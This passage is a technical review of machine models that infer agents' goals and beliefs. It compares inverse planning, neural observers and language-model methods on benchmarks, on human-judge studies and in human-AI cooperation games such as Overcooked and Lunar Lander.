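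Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 agents, then tested it on 480 other trips by the same agents and 480 trips by new agents. For comparison, they hand-built a Bayesian observer that combines how often the agent has visited each destination with how well the current route fits a short path there. This observer therefore has built-in information about routes that the network has to learn. The table shows how often each observer's first choice of destination was correct. Guessing would be correct about 4% of the time.

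| Observer | Half the route, same agents | Half the route, new agents | 90% of the route, same agents | 90% of the route, new agents | Whole route, same agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built Bayesian observer | 34.8% | 40.4% | 67.7% | 71.3% | 93.1% |
| Network with belief and desire outputs | 36.3% | 36.1% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Control that predicts from embeddings | 31.5% | 27.5% | 48.8% | 46.0% | 47.9% |
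| Network that sees only the current route | 28.0% | 26.5% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 44.4% |

At the halfway point, the network is ahead of the Bayesian observer by about seven trips out of 480, and this lead disappears with new agents. At the end of the route, when the agent has reached its destination, the network identifies that destination only 55.6% of the time. The network averages over all the steps, so the last one has little effect on its answer, and it receives no signal that the trip has ended.

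The control in the third row learned from the same belief and desire labels but could use the embeddings directly to predict the destination. It did worse here but better in a second comparison, 25% to 20%, with five random starting points for each network. Forcing predictions through named beliefs and desires therefore doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Its clearer benefit is that researchers can edit the beliefs and desires.

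### Why 76% accuracy is a poor result for beliefs

The belief output was correct for 76.1% of its entries. But the agents believed that about 86.5% of destinations were open, so an observer that always answered "open" would be right more often without finding a single false belief. Doering and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score for the destinations that agents believed were closed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

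Precision is the share of destinations marked as believed closed that the agent did believe were closed. Recall is the share of the agent's false beliefs that the network identified. Always answering "open" scores zero, and the network scored 33.3%. The agent believes that just over three destinations per trip are closed, on average. Together with the accuracy figure, the network's score implies that it marks about five destinations per trip as believed closed and is right about one or two of them.

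A score of zero is easy to beat, since even always answering "closed", which has perfect recall, scores about 24%. The researchers also trained a version on agents with more false beliefs, which raised the F1 score on test trips from 39% to 52%. They conclude that the original score was low largely because false beliefs were rare. But always answering "closed" scores about 46% on the new data, so the network's lead over that strategy fell from about 15 points to about 6.

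False beliefs are hard to detect partly because they may have little visible effect on an agent's behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent goes to the gym on one trip in five when it thinks the gym is open. Even then, it has a 33% chance of not going there in five trips. If the observer starts with a 13.5% probability that the agent thinks the gym is closed, seeing five trips elsewhere raises this only to 32%. For a place the agent visits on one trip in 24, the probability rises only to 16%. Longer records would help if the agent's beliefs stayed the same.

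### Editing the inferred beliefs and desires

Doering and colleagues replaced the inferred desires halfway along the route with an interest in only one other category. This raised the probability of destinations in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. Substituting a more typical mixture of desires raised it by about 15 points.

Changes to the beliefs had much smaller effects. Changing them so that the agent believed its actual destination was closed lowered that destination's predicted probability by only 1.5 points for the original agents and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because agents in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed. A version of the network without the belief output also predicted destinations about as well as the full one, so the full network's predictions make little use of that output.

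In a harder test, the researchers made the same change to the simulated agent's mental state as they had made in the network, then used the simulator to generate a new destination. The edited network's top prediction matched this destination in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data. Its top five predictions included the destination in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five random guesses.

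### What "new agent" means in each test

Five of the seven studies in the table report results for agents or tasks that were new to the observer, but what counts as new differs between them.

| Study | What was new | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Agents trained from other random starting points | The training procedures, kinds of agent and type of world |
| Xu and colleagues | Combinations of objects and places; in some tests, the objects or houses themselves | The way demonstrators chose their paths |
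| Yu and colleagues | Targets; in some tests, the position of a barrier or the use of two legs | The family of tasks and the way demonstrators learned |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Episodes | The 32 types of agent |
| Wu and colleagues | Teammates who were new to each other, but not to a trained observer | The task, and a short list of profiles that included the true reward |
| Wang and colleagues | A teammate from another training run | The map and the training method |
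| Doering and colleagues | Preferences; in some tests, the combination of false beliefs | The town, the categories and the way agents chose routes |

In most cases, the new agents come from the same generator as the training agents. The tests with unfamiliar houses, a moved barrier and disabled legs went further by changing the environment, but the demonstrators still chose actions in the same way. Only the ToMnet experiment with random agents also tested observers on kinds of agent they hadn't trained on, and they predicted those agents less well.

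In the simulated town, the network did about as well with new agents as with the 15 it trained on, so it hadn't simply memorised those 15. But the new agents came from the same generator, so they also went to one destination per trip, took a nearly direct route and never changed their beliefs on the way. The test therefore doesn't show how well the network would do with an agent that runs two errands on one trip, takes an indirect route, or turns back after seeing a notice on the door.

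## Comparisons with people who watch simulated agents

Psychologists usually compare a model's answers with people's answers instead of with the goal or belief stored in a simulated agent. They show people an animation of the agent, ask what it wants or believes, and measure how closely their answers match the model's answers to the same question.

The usual measure is the correlation, r, which is 1 when the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in proportion to people's and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Differences of scale don't affect r, so a model that rated every belief between 0.3 and 0.4 could correlate perfectly with people whose ratings ran from 0.1 to 0.9.

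A model's inferences can match people's and still be wrong about the agent. In many of these animations, accuracy can't be checked because a researcher drew the agent's path, so there are no actual goals or beliefs to compare the inferences with.

### Goals in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports three experiments with volunteers from MIT, 16 in each of the first two and 23 in the third. The volunteers watched small circles move through mazes and were told that the circles were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, each alien headed for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the position of one goal, the alien's path, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

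The models used inverse planning with softmax choice. They assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, so there were no false beliefs to infer. In one version the alien had a single fixed goal, in a second the goal could change along the way, and in a third the alien could stop somewhere else first. A much simpler competing model used only the latest step and predicted that the alien was heading for whatever that step approached.

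In the second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths by one alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and people's average ratings. The researchers fitted each model to some of the animations and tested it on the rest, to avoid favoring models with more adjustable parameters.

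| Model | Goal as the path unfolds | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple model did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. The two models gave different results on a few animations. In these, goal A was in the top right corner, goal B was in the bottom right, and a wall rose from the bottom edge between the alien and both goals. Some aliens went round the top of the wall even though it had a gap. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which is reasonable if an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The simple model rated the goals about equally likely because the latest steps led equally towards both.

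The third experiment shows when people infer a planned stop on the way. A colleague who takes a slightly crooked route home once is probably not planning a stop, but one who goes far out of the way to pass the same market from several different starting points probably is. People's predictions followed this pattern, as did those of the model that allowed a stop. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes in future.

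No version was best throughout, so each close match depends partly on choosing the right kind of goal for the task. Baker and colleagues also fitted α, the number that sets how reliably the alien picks the best action, to people's ratings. For the changing-goal model, the best value was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, although both used the same set of paths. People may have expected more noise in the second experiment because its instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. In a study of this kind, α describes what observers assume about the agent, not how the agent actually behaves.

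### Wants and beliefs at the food trucks

The food-truck study of 2017 added judgments about beliefs. Its 16 participants watched a student walk to lunch in many layouts. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed was in the far parking spot. The display showed which parts of the campus the student could see at each step.

Baker and colleagues compared their full model with two reduced versions. In one, the student always knew where the trucks were, and in the other, walking took no effort. A fourth model left out mental states and predicted people's ratings from the student's movement towards or away from each truck, using ten weights fitted to those ratings.

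In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online judged what an agent must have seen. They could not see the three food carts, but they knew that the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. They rated the six possible arrangements of the carts after each of 19 paths.

| Model | What the student wants | What the student believed | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
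| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues predicted people's judgments of beliefs almost as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues object that the cues' predictions fell into two clusters and missed the gradations in people's ratings, which a correlation partly hides. Even so, the first experiment gives little reason to prefer inverse planning as an account of how people judge beliefs. The support for it comes from the second experiment and from the same model also predicting judgments of desires, which the cues predicted badly.

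One path in that second experiment shows why movement cues are not enough to predict people's answers. The agent looks at the north spot, walks to the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. The north cart cannot be an open A, or the agent would have stayed. If the west cart were C, the agent would have gone on to look for A in the east. So the west cart is probably A but closed, the north cart is B, and the east cart is C. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the full model. Predictions from movement cues correlated only weakly with people's answers, even with 48 weights fitted for this task.

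The 0.91 correlation for desires reflects the model's success in telling seven types of scenario apart. The 73 scenarios in the first experiment fall into these types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. People's desire ratings hardly changed within a type, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.07). Belief ratings were more sensitive to the exact layout, and the model's predictions still correlated weakly with them within types (0.28). This sensitivity may help explain why beliefs were harder to predict.

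The researchers made 78 scenarios but left five out of the analysis because they showed paths that no rational student would have taken. This is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour. But real people sometimes walk in ways that make no sense given what they want and know, and the published correlations don't cover such cases.

### Animations modelled on infant studies

Infants can't rate an agent's beliefs, but they tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In a 1998 study, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. Infants of five and nine months looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though they had already seen it reach left repeatedly. They apparently expected the hand to reach for the same toy.

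*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns this and similar studies into tests for machines. A program watches eight short animations of a shape moving through a gridworld, then a ninth with either an expected or an unexpected ending. In the test based on Woodward's, the shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the shape goes to the same object in its new place. In the unexpected ending, it returns to the old place and goes to the other object.

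The program predicts each step or video frame in turn, and its largest error is the measure of its surprise. It scores a point if that error is larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%. Using the largest error favours the programs a little, because using the average error gave consistently lower scores.

Programs may first train on 28,000 episodes that contain only expected endings. Some episodes show a shape crossing the gridworld to a single object, and others show a shape choosing between two objects right beside it. To pass, a program has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode and predict that a shape will travel to the object it prefers.

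Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks that, like ToMnet, compress an agent's past behaviour into an embedding. Two predicted actions and one predicted video frames. The recurrent networks processed each path step by step.

| Test | Simple action network | Recurrent action network | Recurrent video network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
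| Different agents have different preferences | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| The agent takes an efficient path (endings of equal length) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| An agent that was inefficient before may be so again | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its object | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The simple network's 26.3% is more informative than a score near 50% would be, because it shows that the network had learned that the agent preferred a place, which made its predictions confidently wrong after the swap. The recurrent networks made little use of the agent's history and predicted a walk to the nearer object in about 70% of trials. All three networks predicted efficient paths easily, but the recurrent networks predicted them even for agents that had wandered about in all eight earlier animations. Infants don't expect efficiency from agents they have seen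 move inefficiently.

Gandhi and colleagues thought that inverse planning might do better, but noted that it needs information about the scene that the benchmark did not supply. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applied inverse planning to the benchmark. Its model starts with a prior over agents in general and uses the eight animations to learn what a particular agent likes and how efficiently it moves. The model can therefore infer that one agent wanders and still predict that the next will move efficiently. It reached near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks, far above the learned networks.

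The benchmark's designers decided which endings counted as expected. They extrapolated from infant studies that mostly used hands, puppets and richer cues than plain shapes. In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds, who expected agents to go for objects rather than places and to move efficiently. None of the benchmark's tasks involves a false belief, and Gandhi and colleagues describe a benchmark for perceptions and beliefs as the natural next step.

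### Similar scores, different mistakes

AGENT, the benchmark on which an extended ToMnet struggled with unfamiliar physical layouts, applies the same idea to three-dimensional scenes. To reach one object, an agent might climb a medium ramp but give up at a steep one. To reach another, it might climb only a low ramp. It should then choose the first object when both are within easy reach. The simulator assigns each agent's preferences at random, so every test has a true answer, though hand-written instructions steer the agent's movements.

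Shu and colleagues recruited 300 people online to rate how surprising the endings were, from 0 to 100. In every pair, the average rating was higher for the ending that was surprising according to the simulator. Individual raters ordered about 91% of pairs correctly.

The inverse-planning model rebuilt each scene in a physics engine. From the earlier videos, it inferred the agent's rewards and how much the agent minded effort, then planned a path. The model's surprise was the distance between that path and the one in the video. The table shows the share of pairs that each program ordered correctly.

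| What the program trained on | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of test | 90% | 96% |
| Every type in the scenario except the one tested | 65% | 94% |
| Every scenario except the one tested | 71% | 94% |

With full training, the extended ToMnet scored almost exactly as well as a single person, but it did poorly on different tests. Across the types of test, its accuracy barely correlated with people's (0.06), compared with 0.55 for inverse planning. It was right every time on some preference tests because the less-liked object always lay behind the harder obstacle, and the network had learned that agents avoid hard obstacles. When the obstacles were equal and only the agent's earlier choices showed which object it preferred, accuracy fell to between 57% and 67%.

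The network did worst on a test it had not trained on, in which the surprising ending showed an agent passing straight through a wall. It was right in only 5% of pairs, and nearly always rated the ending where the agent went round the wall as more surprising.

Inverse planning had considerable help from built-in knowledge of solid objects, forces and goals. Both programs also received the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of working them out from the video. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that such information won't always be available in real scenes. They leave open whether a program could learn the physics it needs, and suggest that training on a wider variety of scenes might help networks such as ToMnet.

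### Using language models to score explanations

In all these models, a researcher lists the possible goals in advance and writes a planner for them. That works for three trucks, but a person in a kitchen could be looking for any of dozens of things in dozens of places. Language models contain a lot of information about what people usually do in kitchens, so researchers began to use them for parts of the inference.

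In 2024 Chuanyang Jin and colleagues released MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about a simulated person searching for things in an apartment, with some of the information given in text and the rest in video. Half the questions are about goals and half about beliefs, and each has two possible answers. A typical question states what the person is looking for and asks whether they think it is in the cupboard they are walking towards. The correct answers come from the simulator, so people were scored against them just as the machines were, and got about 93% right.

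Jin and colleagues' own model turns the video and text into a list of who did what and where everything was. It then treats each answer to a question as a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief. For every action, a language model estimates how likely someone with that goal and belief would be to do it. Multiplying these estimates gives the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the model chooses the answer with the higher posterior. The language model replaces the planner, the computationally intensive part of inverse planning, but the hypotheses are still compared explicitly.

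This method scored about 77%, but its language model had been trained on behaviour from the same simulator, so the score reflects performance on a familiar kind of agent. GPT-4V, a leading general-purpose model at the time, answered the questions directly and scored 44%, worse than guessing. The method's design has lasted better than that comparison, since much stronger general-purpose models have appeared and the 44% is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

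AutoToM, which followed in 2025, relies more on the language model, which selects the mental states relevant to a question, proposes possible values for them and estimates all the probabilities. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or goes further back in time, then repeats the inference. AutoToM did about as well on MMToM-QA as the earlier method and could also answer questions from quite different benchmarks, because nobody had to specify a new model for each one.

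This flexibility makes AutoToM's probabilities harder to check than those in a hand-written model, which calculates the probability of walking past a café from a stated utility function and choice rule. AutoToM gets that probability from a language model, so a researcher who doubts it has no calculation to inspect. If the language model has learned a common misconception about how people behave, the inference will include it.

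Kunal Jha and colleagues (2025) used language models to write short programs that would produce an agent's behaviour, such as patrolling a room clockwise and picking up whatever it finds. They then used Bayesian inference to weight the programs by how well they fit the observed actions. In gridworlds and a household simulator, the method predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than rival methods. It suits routines, which people often follow without considering alternatives. But a program that reproduces someone's routine does not necessarily show what the person wants or believes. Accurate prediction is therefore a third kind of evidence, separate from agreement with human judges and from correct inference of the agent's goals and beliefs.

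### Agents with bodies

The agents in most of these studies are points or simple shapes. People watching a real child build a tower also consider how many hands are free and which blocks will fall. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, built a model called GenEA that includes a body and the physics of nearby objects.

GenEA plans at three levels. At the top are actions such as picking up a block, placing it or jumping to a platform. The middle level turns each action into a movement of the limbs, with some random error in where it ends. At the bottom, a physics simulation works out what falls or tips over as a result. Each plan has a cost, the total kinetic energy of its movements:

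P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−κ × cost)

This is softmax over whole plans, similar to Ziebart's softmax over whole paths. The constant κ (kappa) sets how strongly cheaper plans are favoured.

Sixty people took part in each of three experiments. In the first, people saw an agent's opening move with some blocks and judged which of two structures it was building, or saw the finished structure and judged which opening move had led to it. In the second, people judged whether the agent had used one hand or two. In the third, people rated how hard it would be for an agent to cross a row of platforms.

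| Judgement | Correlation between GenEA and people |
|---|---|
| Goal or first action | 0.88 |
| One hand or two | 0.93 |
| Difficulty of crossing | 0.91 |

In each experiment, GenEA matched people more closely than the alternatives, which included simple geometric measures, the same planner without the physics simulation, and ChatGPT 5.0, a vision-language model from the previous year. The comparison with the planner without physics shows most clearly what the third level adds. Sometimes the easiest way to rearrange blocks is to pull one out and let the others drop into place, and a planner that ignores gravity can't find this plan. It also treats wooden and stone platforms the same, whereas people and GenEA both rated the lighter wooden ones harder to cross, presumably because they tip more easily.

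People also answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in the two block experiments. This is some evidence that people's reasoning, as well as their answers, resembles the model's. In the experiment about hands, though, the planner without physics explained response times as well as GenEA did.

GenEA extends inverse planning to richer actions but not to beliefs, since its agents know where every block is and what they are trying to build. A model that matches the difficulty ratings matches only people's impressions of difficulty, because nobody crossed the platforms. If people generally overestimate how far a wooden block will tip, a model could correlate at 0.91 with their ratings and still misjudge which crossings people would actually fail. Shah and colleagues suggest that GenEA could also explain how people would build such structures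 themselves, which would test it against behaviour instead of opinion.

### From judging like people to judging people

Suppose a model's belief ratings correlate with human judges' ratings at a, and the judges' ratings correlate with what the agents really believed at b. The model's correlation with the true beliefs can then be anything from

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

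In the food-truck study, the correlation between the model's inferences and the judges' (a) was 0.78 for beliefs. Nobody knows how well judges' inferences correlate with what real students believe (b), but if b were 0.5, the model's correlation with the students' actual beliefs could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.93. For desires, where a was 0.91, the same b would allow a range of about 0.10 to 0.81. Close agreement with judges narrows the range, but it remains wide unless the judges are accurate.

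The observers' mistakes are also likely to be systematic. Suppose a man walks past a nearby bakery to a distant one out of habit, because he started going there before the nearby one opened. Observers who expect people to take efficient routes to what they want will conclude that he prefers the distant bakery's bread. A model built to match their judgments will make the same mistake. Adding more observers won't correct it, because they all share the assumption that causes it.

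Baker and colleagues think people may plan nearly optimally when walking to food, because humans and their ancestors have always faced that problem. Judgements that assume rationality could well be correct in that setting. But people may also assume rationality in settings where others plan badly, such as choices between gambles. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is why experiments on irrational choice seem so surprising, since people expect others and themselves to be more rational than they turn out to be.

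Ho and Griffiths treat a model of how people decide as separate from a model of how people interpret decisions. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict which of two gambles people will choose, using people's choices in more than 10,000 such problems. With that much data, the networks predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory, including the theory that people maximise expected value to themselves. A model fitted to observers' opinions about the gamblers would instead predict how people interpret those choices.

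The right target depends on the purpose. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind for AI, point out that cognitive scientists study a bias for what it reveals about the mind, while engineers usually treat it as a fault to correct. But an engineer may want a model that reproduces the bias. If a robot reaches towards a cup, the person beside it will guess what it is about to do. A model that reproduces human observers' mistakes can predict that guess, so the engineer can choose a movement that people will interpret correctly.

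When a program must work out what a person wants, human judges' answers are at best a substitute for the person's actual goals. The direct test is to put a person in the agent's place, control what that person can see and gain, and compare the program's inference with what the person was trying to do. Judges could watch recordings of the same people, which would show where both the program and the judges are wrong.

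## Experiments with people acting in games and laboratory tasks

Games and laboratory tasks let researchers test inference programs on real people's mistakes and habits while controlling the rules and payoffs. Some experiments test inference indirectly, by measuring how well a program works with a person. Others compare the program's output with something the experimenter knows, such as where the player went next or what instructions the player received.

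### Sharing a kitchen with a person

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified two-player version in which players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both players see the whole kitchen and share the points. Because both are supposed to pursue the same known goal, a program playing with a person mainly has to predict what the person will do next.

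Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves have beaten experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this success would carry over to cooperation. A program that plays as if others will play perfectly benefits from an opponent's mistakes but can do badly when a partner makes them. For example, when the two are cooking together and a half-full pot needs an onion, the program may go for a dish and leave the onion to the person, who is better placed to add it. If the person also goes for a dish, the pot stays half full.

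Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one of three kinds of program as a partner. The first kind had learned by playing with a copy of itself, the second by playing with a small population of similar programs, and the third by playing with a neural network trained to copy people's moves from fewer than ten recorded games per kitchen. Pairs that included the third kind earned more points than the others in three kitchens, and about as many as the better of the others in the remaining two. Over all five kitchens, the third kind's advantage was statistically significant against both the self-trained partner (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01).

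Carroll and colleagues left out of their analysis 41 games in which people made little attempt to cook and mostly watched the program or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-trained partner fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The self-trained and population-trained programs predicted people's moves badly, which probably explains much of the difference. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually predicted that traffic would flow in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. The partner trained with the human model tended to adapt to the person's route when it was carrying onions. In the two kitchens where this partner did not clearly outperform the others, the human model was poor.

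People also adapted to their partners. In a cramped kitchen, they learned to stay out of the path that the self-trained programs kept taking. Because the pair shares one score, a program can do well when the person has done most of the anticipating.

### Better partners without human data

Carroll and colleagues thought that a program trained in many different kitchens might make up much of the difference without any human data. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained a program only with a copy of itself, but in constantly changing kitchens. When it played with people, it scored higher than programs trained with populations of partners, and people rated it the best teammate of the programs.

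A simpler game suggests why varied surroundings help. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. A program that always plays on the same grid can learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, then fail with a partner that learned the opposite. If the squares move every time, that rule stops working, and responding to where the partner is going becomes more useful.

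Changing the surroundings does not always prevent such conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which both players must stop on the same one of two squares. A program trained by Jha and colleagues' method did well when the squares were in new positions, but when its partner was also new, it earned about half as much as a program trained by Zhang and colleagues' method. That method first trains several programs separately in many layouts. It then trains a final program with six of them as partners, along with earlier, less skilled versions of those six. The final program must also predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

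Seventy-three people played Overcooked with six programs in random order, in two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues' program earned significantly more than each of the other five, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had. None of the six was trained on recordings of people, so the study did not test whether human data would still help.

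The program also predicted its human partners' movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored higher. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the program's internal activity to identify whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. In games with people, the classifier's output loosely matched how much experience with Overcooked the players reported. The program therefore seems to estimate a partner's general skill, but Zhang and colleagues found no detailed representation of what a particular partner intends to do.

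Modelling the partner more explicitly does not guarantee a better score. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents a program that infers which strategy its partner is following and adjusts to it. In tests with artificial partners, in a simulated kitchen where neither player can serve a dish alone, this program scored lower than one that had learned a single general response to a whole population of partners.

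In some kitchens, programs are already better partners than people are. Carroll and colleagues' human-trained partner sometimes earned more with a person than two people earned together. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four programs in the ring-shaped kitchen, and with one of the programs they beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner. But a person and a program still tend to score less than two programs do, according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which attributes the difference to people's varied experience of the game. Better inference can't remove all of this difference, because a slow player limits the score even with a perfect partner.

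### Mistaken beliefs about a game's physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer how players thought a game worked. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers the reward from behaviour, but they took the reward as known and looked for the transition probabilities that the player believed in.

An invented example shows why knowing the player's goal is useful. A spacecraft is falling at 10 metres per second, and its engine can reduce that speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The player fires the engine at a height of 6 metres and crashes. The player may have wanted to crash, but if the observer knows that the player was trying to land, one explanation is that the player expected the engine to slow the craft by at least 8.3 metres per second every second.

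The method applies this reasoning to every recorded action:

Choose T to make Σ log πᵢ(a | s) as large as possible.

T is the physics the player believes in, and the sum runs over all the recorded actions. For each task i, πᵢ is the softmax policy of someone who wants to complete that task and believes the world follows T. The observer calculates πᵢ from the known reward and the candidate T, using the soft Bellman equation.

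One task is not enough to infer what a player believes about a game's physics. If the player only ever flies to one landing site, the observer can explain everything by supposing that the player thinks every button leads there. That explanation fails when there are several landing sites, because the same beliefs have to account for flights to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also suggest a prior that keeps the inferred beliefs close to the real physics.

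Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players whose beliefs they had specified. One player acted as if objects had no inertia and would stop as soon as the push ended, and the method recovered this mistaken belief. In a gridworld, other simulated players were wrong about what their movement keys did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from these players. It inferred accurate ones when the researchers first used tasks with known rewards to learn what each player thought the keys did. Learning the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

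Learning preferences and beliefs together is hard because, as in the lunch example, a strong preference and a confident belief can explain the same action. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reduce this ambiguity with a prior that the agent's beliefs are accurate. The stronger the prior, the closer the method comes to assuming rational expectations, and the less it allows for false beliefs. They note that earlier researchers used such joint models to study human biases, but only in simple, tightly constrained settings.

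### Helping people land

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which a player uses three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, and the researchers varied which came first.

Unaided players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The method found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly, with weaker forces and gentler motion. To help a player, the program calculated where each button press would have taken the craft in this slower game, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that point in the real game.

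With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 to 84 actions per minute, which let them steady the craft with quick corrections. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Reddy and colleagues treat the improvement as support for the inferred beliefs, which nobody could check directly. The improvement is good evidence that the inference was useful, but weaker evidence that players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understands the physics but reacts late will also fire the engine at 6 metres instead of 10, and a slower craft would help that person too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar alternative, in which people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because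 the full calculation is too demanding. The study compared this help only with no help. A third condition, in which a program steadied the craft without using inferred beliefs, would have shown how much the inference contributed.

The study also provides little evidence about differences between players. The program that helped each person had learned from earlier participants' unaided games. When the researchers later fitted the method to each person's own games, they got the same physics, so the players shared the misconception, or the slowness, that the method had found.

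Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, place this work among several methods that need examples of behaviour with known rewards before they can interpret other behaviour. Games provide such examples easily because their rules define what counts as winning.

### Predicting what rescuers will do next

The US defence research agency DARPA funded several studies in which people searched a damaged building for victims in the game Minecraft. A rescuer has many possible goals at any moment, unlike the pilot of a lunar lander, and has to explore because the building no longer matches its floor plan.

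Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, tested whether a neural network trained on artificial rescuers could be used to interpret the behavior of human ones. They recruited eight people, who each played three times, and kept the 18 complete recordings. These were too few to train the network, so they trained it on programs they called "faux humans". They gave these programs habits seen in a small pilot study, such as planning from room to room and choosing among targets by softmax.

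The network predicted whether a rescuer would treat every victim they met or save their time for the critically injured, and which area the rescuer would enter next. Jain and colleagues compared the network with hand-written rules that updated the probability of each answer as evidence arrived, and with 50 people who watched the recordings.

| Observer | Treatment strategy | Next area |
|---|---|---|
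| People watching | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Neural network trained on artificial rescuers | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 98.8% | 68.5% |

The network interpreted real people after learning from artificial ones, which is encouraging for transfer. But the artificial rescuers already included human habits, and the real players searched the same kind of building. The comparison with people's predictions is also rough, because people made predictions at only ten selected moments per recording, while the programs made one at every relevant moment. The rules' near-perfect score for strategy is less impressive because they treated walking past a less injured victim as evidence that the rescuer was saving time for critical ones, which is almost the definition of that strategy.

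Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, had 75 recordings of human players, enough to train directly on human data. Their observer has three parts. Hand-written rules keep a map of what the player has seen, and the map gradually fades to represent forgetting. A neural network uses this map to predict the player's intention, meaning the victim or doorway the player is heading for. A route planner works out the actions that would take the player there.

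The researchers had told some players that critically injured victims earned 30 points and took 15 seconds to treat, while other victims earned 10 points and took half as long. They had also told some of these players that a beep meant a victim was nearby. Oguntola and colleagues used these differences as labels. They trained particular parts of the network to respond to what the player had been told, how much time had passed and what was in view. They then tested the network's predictions on the fifth of the recordings held out from training.

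| Labels used in training | Correct intention, trained from scratch | Correct intention, starting from the unlabelled network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| What was in view | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| What was in view and the time | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| What was in view, the time and what the player knew | 84.0% | 84.1% |

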